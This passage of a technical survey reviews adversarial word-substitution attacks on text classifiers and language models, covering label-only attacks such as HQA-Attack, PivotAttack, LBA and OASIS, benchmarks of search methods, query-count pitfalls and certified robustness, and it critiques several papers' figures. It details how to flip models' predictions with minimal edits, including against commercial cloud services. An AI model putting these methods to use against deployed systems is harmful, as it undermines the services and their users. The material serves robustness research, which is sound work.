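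An attacker can also run SemAttack on a local "student" model, trained to imitate the victim's output probabilities, and then give the resulting texts to the victim. Against BERT on Yelp, this reduced SemAttack's success rate with all three sources from 97.6% to 67.5%. BERT-Attack, which queried the victim directly, achieved 95.4%.

Wang and colleagues also tested SNLI examples made to fool BERT on DeBERTa-XXLarge, a much larger model that they did not query during the search. Misspellings had the highest success rate, at 90.5%. Replacements from BERT embeddings succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 86.4% for TextFooler.

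These rates probably count only examples that had already fooled BERT. Misspellings fooled BERT on 21.2% of SNLI texts in the white-box test, so a transfer rate of 90.5% might correspond to only about 19% of all texts. For the three sources combined, the same calculation gives about 77%.

High transfer rates can also come from invalid examples. If an edit changes the correct label, every accurate model should change its prediction, and each change will count as a success. This is a particular risk on SNLI, where the sentences that SemAttack edited in the white-box test averaged only seven words.

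### Why the query counts aren't comparable

A score-based query returns one set of probabilities for one text. A forward and backward pass takes more computation than a query, but it returns a gradient that estimates the effect of every swap in the text. Wang and colleagues call SemAttack more efficient because it needs fewer than 100 rounds while older attacks need hundreds of queries, but this comparison treats a round and a query as equal. Running time is a more useful measure for white-box attackers, who run the model themselves and therefore pay no fee per query and can't be detected by their queries.

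Query counts for transfer attacks include only queries to the victim, not the work on the local model. Against XLNet on SST-2, T-PGD averaged 211 queries and BERT-Attack 67, with nearly the same success rate. When Yuan and colleagues limited T-PGD to 500 steps, it used 90 queries and succeeded on 89.3% of texts. An attacker with a strict query limit might still prefer T-PGD to BERT-Attack because it works without the victim's output probabilities, but it can also need hundreds of gradient steps per text.

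GBDA and TextFooler run a classifier about equally often on IMDB. GBDA's 116 queries are about a tenth of TextFooler's 1,134, but that count leaves out the 1,000 mixtures GBDA first puts through GPT-2, with a backward pass for each. Guo and colleagues report that GBDA takes about 20 seconds per example, which they describe as similar to BERT-Attack.

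## Search when only the predicted label is visible

When the victim model returns only a label, an edit that almost flips the prediction looks the same as one that has no effect. TextFooler's deletion ranking would be almost useless here, because deleting one word rarely flips the label, so nearly all the words would tie.

Most label-only attacks start from a text whose label has already flipped. They then use each query to check whether moving the text slightly closer to the original brings back the correct label.

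### Flip the label, then repair the text

The usual attack has two stages:

1. Replace random nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label flips.
2. Restore original words or switch to closer synonyms, keeping only the changes that leave the label flipped.

The search no longer tries to raise the victim's score. If $f(x)$ is the predicted label, its aim is

$$\max_{x'} \; \text{Sim}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

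where $\text{Sim}$ is the sentence similarity, usually from USE. The attacker computes similarity without querying the victim, so it can sort possible repairs before testing any of them.

Suppose the random start replaces all three words in the review, which flips the label. Restoring B or C brings back the correct label, but restoring A gives BC, and the label stays flipped. Restoring either of the remaining words would bring back the correct label, so the attack stops with two words changed. It uses seven queries, the same number as greedy search with a deletion ranking, which changed all three words.

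Flipping the label with a random start is easy, but it damages the text. In *HQA-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the random start alone against a convolutional network. It cut accuracy on MR to 0.7%, but it changed 39.2% of the words and left a similarity to the original text of only 0.18. Their full attack, which repairs the text after the random start, changed 11.2% of the words and left a similarity of 0.75.

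The start determines whether the attack succeeds, so attacks that share a start also share a success rate, and papers compare them by similarity and perturbation rate instead. Ye, Miao and colleagues gave score-based attacks the same random start as their own label-only attack, *TextHoaxer*, and only labels to guide the repairs. Against BERT on MR, the adapted TextFooler ended with 16.3% of the words changed, compared with 11.9% for TextHoaxer.

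### The genetic attack, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi published the first label-only attack of this kind in 2021. Later papers call it HLBB, HLGA or HLA. After the random start, it restores some of the original words and then runs a genetic algorithm. It measures fitness by similarity to the original text, whereas score-based genetic attacks use the victim's probabilities. It also has to query the victim to check which members of the population still have a flipped label. Ye and colleagues argue that when the query budget is small, these checks leave too few queries for improving the text.

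TextHoaxer, from 2022, improves a single text instead. It represents the edit as a matrix $P$, in which row $p_i$ is the difference between the embeddings of the new and original words at position $i$. It minimises

$$-\lambda_1\,\text{Sim}(x, x') + \lambda_2 \sum_i \|p_i\|^2 + \lambda_3 \sum_i |\gamma_i|$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the magnitude of $p_i$. The second term favours close substitutes, and the third favours fewer changes. The attack repeats these steps:

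1. Add random noise to $P$.
2. Build a neighbouring text from the noisy matrix. Starting from the original, replace the words with the largest perturbations first, choosing the synonym nearest to each shifted vector, until the label flips.
3. If the neighbouring text is more similar to the original than the current one, move $P$ in the direction of the noise. Otherwise, move it the opposite way.
4. Adjust the magnitudes, convert the result back into words and keep the most similar flipped text found so far.

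TextHoaxer estimates the gradient of sentence similarity by trying one random direction at a time and, unlike white-box attacks, doesn't need the victim model's gradient. Each estimate is crude because word vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which gives even a 20-word review thousands of independent directions.

Liu and colleagues describe LeapAttack, also from 2022, as moving the text towards the decision boundary, where one more change could bring back the correct label. The attack then estimates a gradient from random samples and looks for words that fit the estimate. It samples near the boundary because small changes far from it almost all give the same label and so don't indicate its direction.

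### SSPAttack and HQA-Attack

The research group behind HQA-Attack developed two attacks that restore as many original words as possible before looking for better synonyms. The simpler one appears in Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *SSPAttack*, also from 2023. It works as follows:

1. Restore each changed word on its own. Rank the restorations that keep the label flipped by the similarity they give.
2. Restore words in that order until another restoration would bring back the correct label.
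3. For each word still changed, query a few random synonyms and choose one that keeps the label flipped. This is the anchor.
4. Take the synonyms that are closer to the anchor than to the original word. Query them in order of similarity to the original and choose the first that keeps the label flipped.

The last step assumes that words similar to the anchor affect the victim in a similar way.

HQA-Attack recalculates the ranking after every restoration, because restoring one word changes the effect of restoring the others. This is more accurate but can take more queries. If it tests every remaining word each time, restoring ten changed words could take 55 queries (10 + 9 + … + 1), compared with about 20 for SSPAttack.

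The attack saves queries when it looks for better synonyms. For each changed word, it queries the model with up to five random synonyms and keeps the most similar one that leaves the label flipped, called the transition word. It then takes five synonyms of the transition word and measures how each would change the sentence similarity. It uses these changes as weights to average a direction in the embedding space, towards words that raise similarity and away from words that lower it. If one synonym raises similarity by 0.03 and another lowers it by 0.01, their weights are 0.75 and −0.25. Calculating the direction takes no queries, so after choosing the transition word, the attack queries the model only to check the words it finds in that direction.

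The table shows the share of words changed against BERT with 1,000 queries, with similarity in brackets.

| Attack | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2021) | 14.5% (0.63) | 17.8% (0.61) | 10.4% (0.72) | 5.6% (0.83) |
| TextHoaxer | 11.9% (0.67) | 15.8% (0.63) | 9.6% (0.74) | 5.2% (0.85) |
| LeapAttack | 14.6% (0.62) | 16.1% (0.63) | 9.9% (0.73) | 5.0% (0.84) |
| HQA-Attack | 11.1% (0.74) | 11.0% (0.74) | 6.8% (0.82) | 3.6% (0.89) |

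All four attacks had the same random start and the same 50 counter-fitted neighbours for each word, so the comparison is a fair test of the search methods. Restoring words explains much of HQA-Attack's advantage. Against a convolutional network on Yelp, the full attack changed 6.3% of the words, compared with 19.3% without restoration and 7.9% without the synonym search.

HQA-Attack's paper doesn't include a comparison with SSPAttack, a simpler attack that may be just as good. Against BERT, SSPAttack changed a smaller share of words in its own paper than HQA-Attack did in its paper on all five classification datasets, including 10.1% on AG News and 2.5% on IMDB. Its similarity was also higher on three of the five. TextHoaxer's results are nearly the same in both papers, which suggests similar settings, but the genetic attack's results differ, with a similarity on AG News of 0.69 in SSPAttack's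 paper and 0.61 in HQA-Attack's.

Liu and colleagues also attacked two commercial services, Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, with 350 queries for each of 100 MR reviews. HQA-Attack changed 7.1% of the words against Google's service and 6.2% against Alibaba's, nearly the same as TextHoaxer. Its similarity scores were higher than TextHoaxer's, at 0.82 versus 0.76 on Google and 0.83 versus 0.78 on Alibaba.

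Adversarial training made the random start less reliable. On AG News, the random start reduced an ordinary BERT's accuracy to 2.8%, but three adversarially trained versions still had accuracies of 12.6% to 21.7%. Repair cannot help when the random start fails to flip the label.

### PivotAttack

PivotAttack, the March 2026 attack by Liang and colleagues, starts from the original text instead of a heavily edited one. It looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that keeps the prediction stable as long as they stay in place. It measures stability by masking other words at random:

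$$p_S = \Pr\left(f(z) = f(x)\right)$$

where $z$ is a randomly masked text in which every word in the set $S$ remains. The attack works as follows:

1. Mask random words a few times. If the label seems too stable to flip, give up on the text.
2. Estimate $p_S$ for each word on its own and keep the best. Add one word at a time until $p_S$ reaches 0.85 or this stage has used 80% of the budget.
3. Replace the words in the pivot set with near neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors, favouring those that keep the sentence most similar to the original.
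4. If queries remain, continue with the other words that scored highest in step 2.

The three-word review shows why stability can be a better guide than importance. Suppose the attack tests stability by holding one word fixed and replacing each of the others half the time, using the substitutes instead of masks. If it holds B or C fixed, no combination of the other replacements flips the label. If it holds A fixed, the label still flips in one case out of four, when both B and C change. The attack therefore ranks B and C above A and finds BC, although A has the largest effect on its own.

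Estimating $p_S$ for many sets takes many queries. PivotAttack treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler decides which slot machines to play. Each set is a machine, and each query tests one random text for that set. The KL-LUCB algorithm directs queries to the sets whose estimates most need separating.

However, the published settings make its statistical guarantees almost meaningless. They require only a 15% chance that the chosen set is within 0.9 of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also make a few samples look conclusive. If the label survives all $N$ random maskings in step 1, the lower bound on its stability is $\delta^{1/N}$, where $\delta$ is the permitted error. The paper's values of $\delta = 0.85$ and $N = 5$ give a bound of 0.97, while a conventional $\delta$ of 0.05 would give 0.55. A small budget may justify such rough estimates, but the method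 is then a heuristic.

Liang and colleagues compared PivotAttack with seven label-only attacks, including four not yet described:

- TextHacker (2022) keeps a table of word importance, which it updates according to which edits flipped the label.
- LimeAttack (2024) estimates importance with LIME and then uses beam search.
- HyGloadAttack (2024) combines a search in the embedding space with word exchanges, and starts from random points to avoid local optima.
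- VIWHard (2025) uses a local model to find important words, a masked language model to propose replacements and a genetic algorithm to choose among them.

The table gives success rates with 100 queries. Qwen2.5 is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned for each task.

| Dataset | BERT: PivotAttack | BERT: best other attack | Qwen2.5: PivotAttack | Qwen2.5: best other attack |
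|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 47.5% | 41.3% | 32.1% | 30.0% |
| SST-2 | 30.6% | 27.2% | 29.6% | 26.8% |
| Yahoo | 39.7% | 39.0% | 46.2% | 45.8% |
| Amazon | 15.5% | 16.3% | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| Yelp | 9.7% | 9.7% | 3.9% | 3.7% |

PivotAttack did best or tied for best in nine of these ten cases, usually by a small margin. Against BERT on Yelp, it changed 1.0% of the words in the reviews, while HyGloadAttack changed 2.1% for the same success rate.

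These success rates are far lower than those of a random start because the study limits how much of a text may change. Liang and colleagues excluded SST-2 sentences of ten words or fewer as too short for their limit, which implies that an attack could change at most about 10% of the words. They don't say whether all the attacks used the same candidate words, and VIWHard normally takes its candidates from a different source than PivotAttack does.

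The paper's highest success rate, 93.5%, is weak evidence that the attack is effective. It comes from testing Qwen2.5, without fine-tuning, on Yahoo, a dataset of questions on ten topics. The model's accuracy there was only 23.7% before the attack. LimeAttack succeeded on 92.7% of the same texts.

An ablation suggests that starting from the original text matters more than finding the pivot set. Against a recurrent network, choosing random words instead of pivot words lowered the attack's success rate from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. On Yelp, the random-word version still beat LimeAttack, which had a success rate of 11.9%.

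### LBA

LBA, from July 2026, returns to the random start but tries to avoid wasting queries on unpromising repairs. Guo and colleagues use a version of the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rule as a filter before each query:

1. Create a flipped text at random and restore some of its words.
2. Choose a random position among those still changed and insert a random synonym.
3. Calculate an acceptance score from the text's quality and the record of earlier flips.
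4. If the score exceeds a random threshold, query the victim. Otherwise, discard the proposal without a query.
5. If the label is flipped, update the record and try to restore more original words.

The target function multiplies two factors, $A(x') \cdot Q(x', x)$. The quality factor $Q$ is the prior knowledge, which the attack has before it queries anything. It gives a weight of 0.50 to changing fewer words, 0.25 to sentence similarity, 0.15 to grammar and 0.10 to perplexity. The factor $A$ is the posterior knowledge. If position $j$ has taken part in $n_j$ successful flips, then

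$$A(x') = \frac{e^{n_j}}{\sum_t e^{n_t}}$$

where $j$ is the position that the proposal changes. These weights quickly become uneven. A position with five flips gets about 20 times the weight of one with two, so early luck could keep the search at a few positions.

Two of the printed formulas also seem to have the wrong sign. The perplexity term has a positive weight, although perplexity rises as the text becomes less fluent. The correction for uneven proposals favours texts that are less similar to the original; for example, it multiplies the acceptance score by about 0.90 when similarity rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The program may differ from the formulas, since the reported texts score well on both fluency and similarity.

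Guo and colleagues set three query budgets for each dataset, and queries used for the random start counted toward them. The table covers the smallest and largest budgets for BERT. "Next best" is the lowest perturbation rate among the genetic attack, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack.

| Dataset | Queries | Success rate, all five attacks | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
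| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 14.4% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| | 300 | 87.7% | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| | 600 | 99.6% | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |
| | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7% | 8.8% |

LBA's advantage is largest when the query budget is small or the texts are long. At the largest budgets for MR and AG News, its similarity was almost identical to HQA-Attack's. All the label-only attacks created the random start in the same way, but Guo and colleagues don't say whether they also used the same candidate sets during the repairs.

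With 50 queries on MR, TextFooler succeeded on only 13.7% of texts despite having access to BERT's probabilities, while the random start reached 90.7% using only labels. TextFooler spends many of its first queries ranking words and then changes them one at a time, whereas the random start can change much of the text before its next query. An attacker therefore gains little from seeing probabilities if the only goal is to flip the label, but gains more if the edit must also be small.

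With 1,000 queries against BERT on IMDB, HQA-Attack does much worse here than in its own paper, changing 10.1% of the words instead of 3.6%. LBA's 3.7% would therefore be no improvement on HQA-Attack's original result. The studies used different samples and possibly different copies of BERT, which may explain the gap.

Using the record of earlier flips to filter texts makes a query more likely to find a flipped label. In a test on MR, 28.8% of the texts that passed the filter had a flipped label, compared with 21.8% when the filter considered only quality.

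With a budget of 100 queries, human readers gave the original label to 70.4% of the MR reviews edited by LBA and 65.2% of those edited by HQA-Attack. On IMDB, with 700 queries, the figures were 90.6% and 88.3%. In the HQA-Attack study, readers had labelled 87.4% of that attack's edited MR reviews correctly. That study's main experiments used 1,000 queries, so the larger budget may explain part of the difference from 65.2%.

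LBA also changed the fewest words against Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-4o, but some of its edits are easy to notice. In an altered restaurant review that flipped Llama 2's prediction, it had replaced "notch" in "top notch" with "buttocks".

### OASIS

Different attacks succeed on different texts, so an attacker can try a second attack when the first one fails. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, August 2026) searches for the best sequence of three label-only attacks from a pool of seven. Each attack starts from the original text, and all three share one query budget. The sequence stops when an attack flips the label with at most 10% of the words changed and a similarity of at least 0.9.

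Chen and colleagues chose the sequence once, using 100 MR reviews and BERT, and then applied it to other datasets and victim models. A genetic algorithm evolved 30 sequences for ten generations to find ones with a high success rate and a low perturbation rate. A second procedure then chose a compromise from the best trade-offs, which was HQA-Attack, followed by VIWHard and then TextHacker.

The genetic algorithm was probably unnecessary. Seven attacks form only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered sequences of three. The algorithm runs up to 330 evaluations, 30 for the initial sequences and 30 for each of ten generations, so testing every sequence once could have taken fewer evaluations.

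The next table shows success rates with 1,000 queries. The Qwen2.5 model is again a fine-tuned version.

| Victim model | Dataset | Best single attack | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | SST-2 | 36.5% | 52.3% |
| | AG News | 59.1% | 60.3% |
| DistilBERT | Yahoo | 55.6% | 61.2% |
| | Yelp | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | SST-2 | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| | Yahoo | 55.8% | 56.5% |

The sequence beat the best single attack on all 20 combinations of dataset and victim model, by 0.3 to 15.8 percentage points, with a median gain of 3.3 points. Chen and colleagues kept the budget and limits fixed but don't say whether the attacks drew on the same candidate words. Some of the gain may therefore come from a wider choice of words instead of a different search.

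The order of the attacks can matter a great deal. When the researchers selected a sequence by success rate alone, they got VIWHard, followed by HQA-Attack and then TextHoaxer. Against Qwen2.5 on SST-2, this sequence succeeded on 40.8% of texts, close to the chosen sequence's 42.0%. On Yahoo, where texts average 151 words, it succeeded on 27.3%, compared with 56.5% for the chosen sequence. VIWHard may have used most of the shared budget on these longer texts before HQA-Attack started.

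The smaller gains may be unreliable. Running HQA-Attack, then TextHoaxer, then SSPAttack succeeded on 49.5% of Yahoo texts, while HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8%. Adding attacks after HQA-Attack shouldn't lower the success rate, so either the settings differed or results vary by several points between runs.

Success rates also depend heavily on the limits placed on the attack. In the PivotAttack study, LimeAttack succeeded against fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on 25.6% of SST-2 texts with 100 queries, but here it succeeded on only 22.9% with 1,000. The similarity requirement probably explains why ten times as many queries didn't help. None of the three 2026 papers compares its attack with either of the other two.

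## Search methods compared at equal search space and query budget

New search methods usually come with new candidates or different filters, and these changes alone may explain a higher published success rate. Yoo and colleagues give two examples of unfair comparisons. Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the genetic attack, although TextFooler filters edits with a sentence encoder and the genetic attack uses a language model. Zhang and colleagues claimed that their Metropolis-Hastings sampler beat the genetic attack, but the sampler had no constraint to preserve the text's meaning.

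In 2020, Yoo and colleagues compared the main search methods of the time in identical search spaces, so that any difference in success had to come from the search method.

### The benchmark

The benchmark has three search spaces, which take candidate words from counter-fitted vectors, HowNet and WordNet respectively. All three require a substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word. The WordNet space also requires a USE similarity of at least 0.9, while the other two require a BERTScore of at least 0.9. The counter-fitted space also requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the original word and its substitute. No attack may change a stop word or change the same word twice.

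Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 MR reviews and 1,000 SNLI pairs. They published results for every pairing of model and dataset except the LSTM on SNLI, which makes 15 scenarios across the three search spaces. The table shows the success rates against BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search method | Counter-fitted vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
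|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Ranking by gradient | 33.2% (55) | 53.7% (94) | 77.6% (189) |
| Ranking by masking | 33.2% (187) | 55.3% (232) | 92.3% (344) |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| PWWS's ranking | 35.3% (259) | 58.2% (395) | 95.1% (1,300) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
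| Full greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam of 4 | 42.0% (2,857) | 65.9% (5,033) | 95.0% (10,766) |
| Beam of 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

The search space mattered more than the search method. With counter-fitted candidates, the best method's success rate was 17 percentage points higher than the worst's. Keeping the masking-based ranking but switching from counter-fitted to HowNet candidates raised the success rate by 59 points. Replacing words in random order with HowNet candidates used 279 queries and succeeded far more often than particle swarm optimisation with counter-fitted candidates, which used over 20,000.

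Results were similar on the other datasets and with the LSTM. Across the five combinations of victim model and dataset, switching to HowNet raised the masking ranking's success rate by 36 to 66 points. The widest gap between any two search methods in the same space was 34 points.

Not all of the extra successes with HowNet are useful to an attacker. HowNet candidates skip the word-similarity test, and the database allows swaps such as "pie" to "popcorn". Yoo and colleagues measured quality only with automatic metrics, so their results don't show how many edits preserved the correct label.

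### What the more expensive searches gained

Over the 15 scenarios, particle swarm optimisation had a success rate 1.2 percentage points higher than beam search with a width of eight, but it needed about six times as many queries, even excluding one extreme case. Nearly all of the gain in success rate came from Yelp. On the short texts of MR and SNLI, the two methods' success rates differed by at most 1.2 points, and beam search sometimes did better.

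The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than beam search with a width of eight in only one scenario, although it used more queries in 11. PWWS's ranking beat the other rankings, but it used more queries than full greedy search in eight scenarios, and its success rate was 2.5 percentage points lower on average.

Access to gradients didn't improve the ranking. In 12 of the 15 scenarios, masking and deletion did at least as well as ranking words by gradient norm. Ranking of any kind also mattered less here than in TextFooler's original test on MR. Against BERT on Yelp, random order did 20 points worse than masking with HowNet candidates, but only three points worse with counter-fitted ones.

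Extra queries also led to smaller edits, at least for beam search. Yoo and colleagues compared quality on texts that every method had attacked successfully. With counter-fitted candidates against BERT on Yelp, beam search with a width of eight replaced 3.2% of the words, compared with 6.5% for masking-based ranking and 6.6% for particle swarm optimisation. The edited texts' perplexity rose by 20% with beam search and by 47% with particle swarm optimisation.

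### Success at a fixed query budget

Yoo and colleagues also plotted success rates against the query budget, up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI.

At the smallest budgets, random order and the gradient ranking lead because they start replacing words immediately. The masking and deletion rankings first use one query per word, but they soon overtake random order. On Yelp and MR, full greedy search and beam search pass the ranked methods as the budget grows, while the two population methods lag behind. Against BERT on Yelp, the swarm method's successful attacks averaged more than 20,000 queries in every search space, so the plot ends too early to show much of its final advantage.

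Ranked methods are better suited to longer texts, because full greedy and beam search rescan the whole text at every step. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and a ranked search for anything longer than a few sentences. Beam search and particle swarm optimisation are the better choices when queries are unlimited.

SNLI is an exception to the pattern at small budgets, because ranking the words often uses more queries than it saves. With counter-fitted candidates against BERT, full greedy search needed seven queries per successful attack, compared with 22 for the masking ranking. If the filters leave fewer than one allowed candidate per word on average, testing every allowed replacement takes fewer queries than ranking the words. With HowNet's larger candidate sets, full greedy search needed 77 queries and the masking ranking needed 47.

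Later tests confirm that the population methods are a poor choice when queries are scarce. *TextHacker* (2022) reports that, with up to 2,000 queries against BERT on IMDB, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation did much worse than three label-only attacks, although the population methods had access to the model's probabilities. Their success rates rose quickly at larger budgets but stayed below that of the paper's own attack.

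The leading attack can also change over a narrow range of budgets. In one test by Guo and colleagues, TextFooler succeeded on 26% of texts and TextBugger on 42% at the smallest of three budgets. At the largest budget, which was at most three times the smallest, TextFooler succeeded on 96% and TextBugger on 78%. TextBugger can also misspell words, so the two attacks have different search spaces and the reversal isn't due to search alone.

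Even among recent label-only attacks, a larger budget can widen or narrow the gap between methods. LBA's advantage in words changed shrank as its budget grew. Liang and colleagues found that PivotAttack's advantage in success rate grew when they raised the budget from 50 to 500 queries against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on MR. They attribute this to the extra queries their bandit procedure could use to identify pivot words.

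### Do simple heuristics suffice?

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, questioned whether the benchmark could measure search at all. They had set out to bring a successful image attack to text. Their attack, DiscreteZOO, estimates a gradient from scores alone. It samples $n$ neighbours of a word and calculates the direction

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\text{score}(x_k) - \text{score}(x)}{\|e_k - e\|}\, u_k$$

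where $e$ is the word's embedding, $e_k$ is the embedding of neighbour $k$, $x_k$ is the text with that neighbour inserted, and $u_k$ is the unit vector pointing from $e$ to $e_k$. The attack moves the embedding in this direction and takes the nearest real word.

The comparison included three much simpler methods. The first visits the words in random order, inserts one random neighbour at each position and keeps it if the score rises. The second always inserts the farthest allowed neighbour instead. The third, continued sampling, goes through the text repeatedly until the label flips or it reaches a sample limit.

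The next table gives results against BERT on MR, with query counts in brackets. The strict setting uses the benchmark's counter-fitted space. The relaxed setting lowers both of that space's similarity thresholds from 0.9 to 0.7. The last setting removes all filters but still limits each word's substitutes to its 50 nearest neighbours.

| Method | Strict (0.9) | Relaxed (0.7) | No filters |
|---|---|---|---|
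| One random neighbour | 11.5% (5) | 33.6% (9) | 68.3% (12) |
| Farthest neighbour | 12.3% (5) | 36.1% (8) | 78.3% (11) |
| Continued sampling | 17.3% (15) | 63.9% (18) | 98.7% (16) |
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4% (33) | 60.5% (66) | 97.9% (119) |
| Ranking by masking | 17.8% (30) | 78.2% (67) | 99.6% (154) |
| Full greedy | 20.6% (35) | 84.6% (209) | 100% (1,112) |
| Beam of 8 | 21.8% (175) | 90.2% (933) | 100% (2,504) |

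In the strict setting, there are very few substitutes to search. At a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9, words in the counter-fitted vocabulary have 0.72 neighbours on average, or 2.63 among words that have any. About 73% of the words therefore have no substitute, even before the other filters apply. Without filters, almost any method that keeps searching flips the label.

Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's constraints are too strict and its victim models too easy to fool for useful research on search methods. Their appendix results with relaxed constraints support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. Beam search with a width of eight beat continued sampling by 26 points on MR but by only six on SNLI, where continued sampling used about 10 queries and beam search used 117.

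Low query counts come with lower-quality adversarial examples. In the relaxed setting on MR, continued sampling replaced 27.9% of the words, nearly twice as many as beam search. Continued sampling also has an unfair advantage because it can change the same word more than once and so drift further from the original.

The study also partly replicates the original benchmark. On MR in the strict setting, full greedy search and both beam searches had the same success rates as in the original. The genetic algorithm used 2,659 queries per text, compared with 516 in the original, and its success rate was 19.4% instead of 21.8%.

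The best evidence that search still matters comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested Bayesian optimisation in each older attack's own search space. On AG News, with TextFooler's candidates and filters, it raised the success rate against BERT from 84.7% to 96.0% and reduced the average number of queries from 346 to 154. On IMDB, with HowNet candidates, Bayesian optimisation and particle swarm optimisation both succeeded on every review, but Bayesian optimisation averaged 352 queries and particle swarm optimisation 113,343. Lee and colleagues didn't test continued sampling, so it is unknown how much of this saving a simple heuristic could match.

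### Methods missing from the benchmark

Yoo and colleagues left out the Metropolis-Hastings sampler because they couldn't replicate its published results. They also didn't test label-only attacks or local search. Liu and colleagues later compared local search with older methods in the same search spaces.

Simulated annealing is also missing from both this benchmark and the tests by Berger and colleagues. The BESA and ATGSL papers don't isolate the effect of annealing, because their attacks differ from the ones they are compared with in candidates and filters as well as search. A fair test would give annealing, full greedy search and continued sampling the same candidates, filters and query budget. It would also need a version of annealing that can restore original words, which neither attack's algorithm can do as printed.

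### What query counts leave out

A query count leaves out any computation the attacker does without the victim model. Maheshwary and colleagues' ranking by attention and hashing uses 75% fewer queries than older attacks on average, but it is only 50% faster. It runs a sentence encoder on the candidates for every word and needs an attention model trained beforehand. Bayesian optimisation has to refit its surrogate as queries accumulate. In the benchmark, ranking by gradient used about as many queries as random order, so the count apparently excludes the gradient computation.

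Studies also average query counts over different sets of texts. Yoo and colleagues include only successful attacks, while Lee and colleagues include failed ones too. The difference is large for methods that often fail, since a failed search usually continues until it runs out of words or budget. The masking ranking's average of 187 queries on Yelp excludes the two thirds of reviews on which it failed.

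Repeated queries also confuse comparisons. Population methods and annealing can return to a text they have already tested, which uses another query unless the program stored the earlier result. Lee and colleagues exclude texts they have already queried from each new batch.

### What a failed attack shows

A model's robust accuracy is the share of texts that it classifies correctly under every allowed edit. Attacks can only overestimate this number, because they may miss an edit that works. Certification, which proves that no allowed edit can flip a prediction, can only underestimate it, because some robust predictions are too hard to prove. For the same texts and search space,

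$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The upper bound on robustness can be loose. With counter-fitted candidates on Yelp, the masking ranking failed on 66.8% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, but particle swarm optimisation failed on only 52.8%, so BERT is robust on at most 52.8% of them. On SNLI in the same kind of space, full greedy search, both beam searches and particle swarm optimisation all succeeded on about 20% of texts. This agreement suggests that they found nearly every text that could be attacked, but it doesn't prove it.

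When the search space is small, an exact search can determine whether a successful attack exists. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) reports such a test in another field, where an attacker corrupts the examples from which a system infers a program. In two sets of tasks that required two changes, exact search found successful attacks and greedy search found none. The first change looked harmless until the second was made, as with B and C in the three-word review. Beam search with a width of 32 matched exact search in every case. The paper concludes that "a failed greedy attack is weak evidence".

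Certification avoids this problem by bounding the effect of all allowed edits at once. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, do this by limiting how steeply a network's output can change and how sharply it can curve. If an edit changes the embeddings by $\delta$, output $F_i$ satisfies

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \;\leq\; \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

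where $M_{ij}$ is the largest possible slope of the output in direction $j$, and $T_{ijk}$ limits the curvature. If the outputs are label scores and the bound is too small for any wrong label to overtake the correct one, no allowed edit can flip the prediction. Training penalises large values of $M$ and $T$.

This bound is looser than one based on slope alone, although the paper presents it as tighter. Since $M$ limits the slope everywhere, the first sum already limits the total change, and the second can only raise that limit. The curvature term would help if the first sum used the actual slope at $x$ instead of the largest possible one. Penalising curvature during training may still make a model more robust in practice.

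On Yahoo, a convolutional network has 90.7% accuracy under the particle swarm attack, measured only on texts that it had classified correctly before the attack. The paper's introduction wrongly calls this figure "certified robust accuracy". The network's accuracy on unedited texts is 63.3%, so it classified about 57% of all texts correctly both before and after the attack. PWWS was more effective, lowering this share to 56%.

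The reported improvement of 23.4 points over an older defence may come from this way of counting. The older defence has 67.3% accuracy under the same attack and 72.8% on unedited texts. None of the older defences is more accurate under attack than on unedited texts, which suggests that their figures cover all texts, including those misclassified before the attack. If so, the comparable figure for the new network is 57%, about ten points lower than the older defence's 67.3%.

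Bouri and colleagues report only accuracy on unedited texts and accuracy under attack, so the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy remains unknown. Measuring it would also require the attacks and the certification to cover the same edits. The theory covers up to eight GloVe neighbours per word, while the attacks took their words from WordNet, HowNet and counter-fitted vectors. A proof for the GloVe neighbours wouldn't rule out a successful attack with a word from another source.

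## What meaning constraints do to attack success

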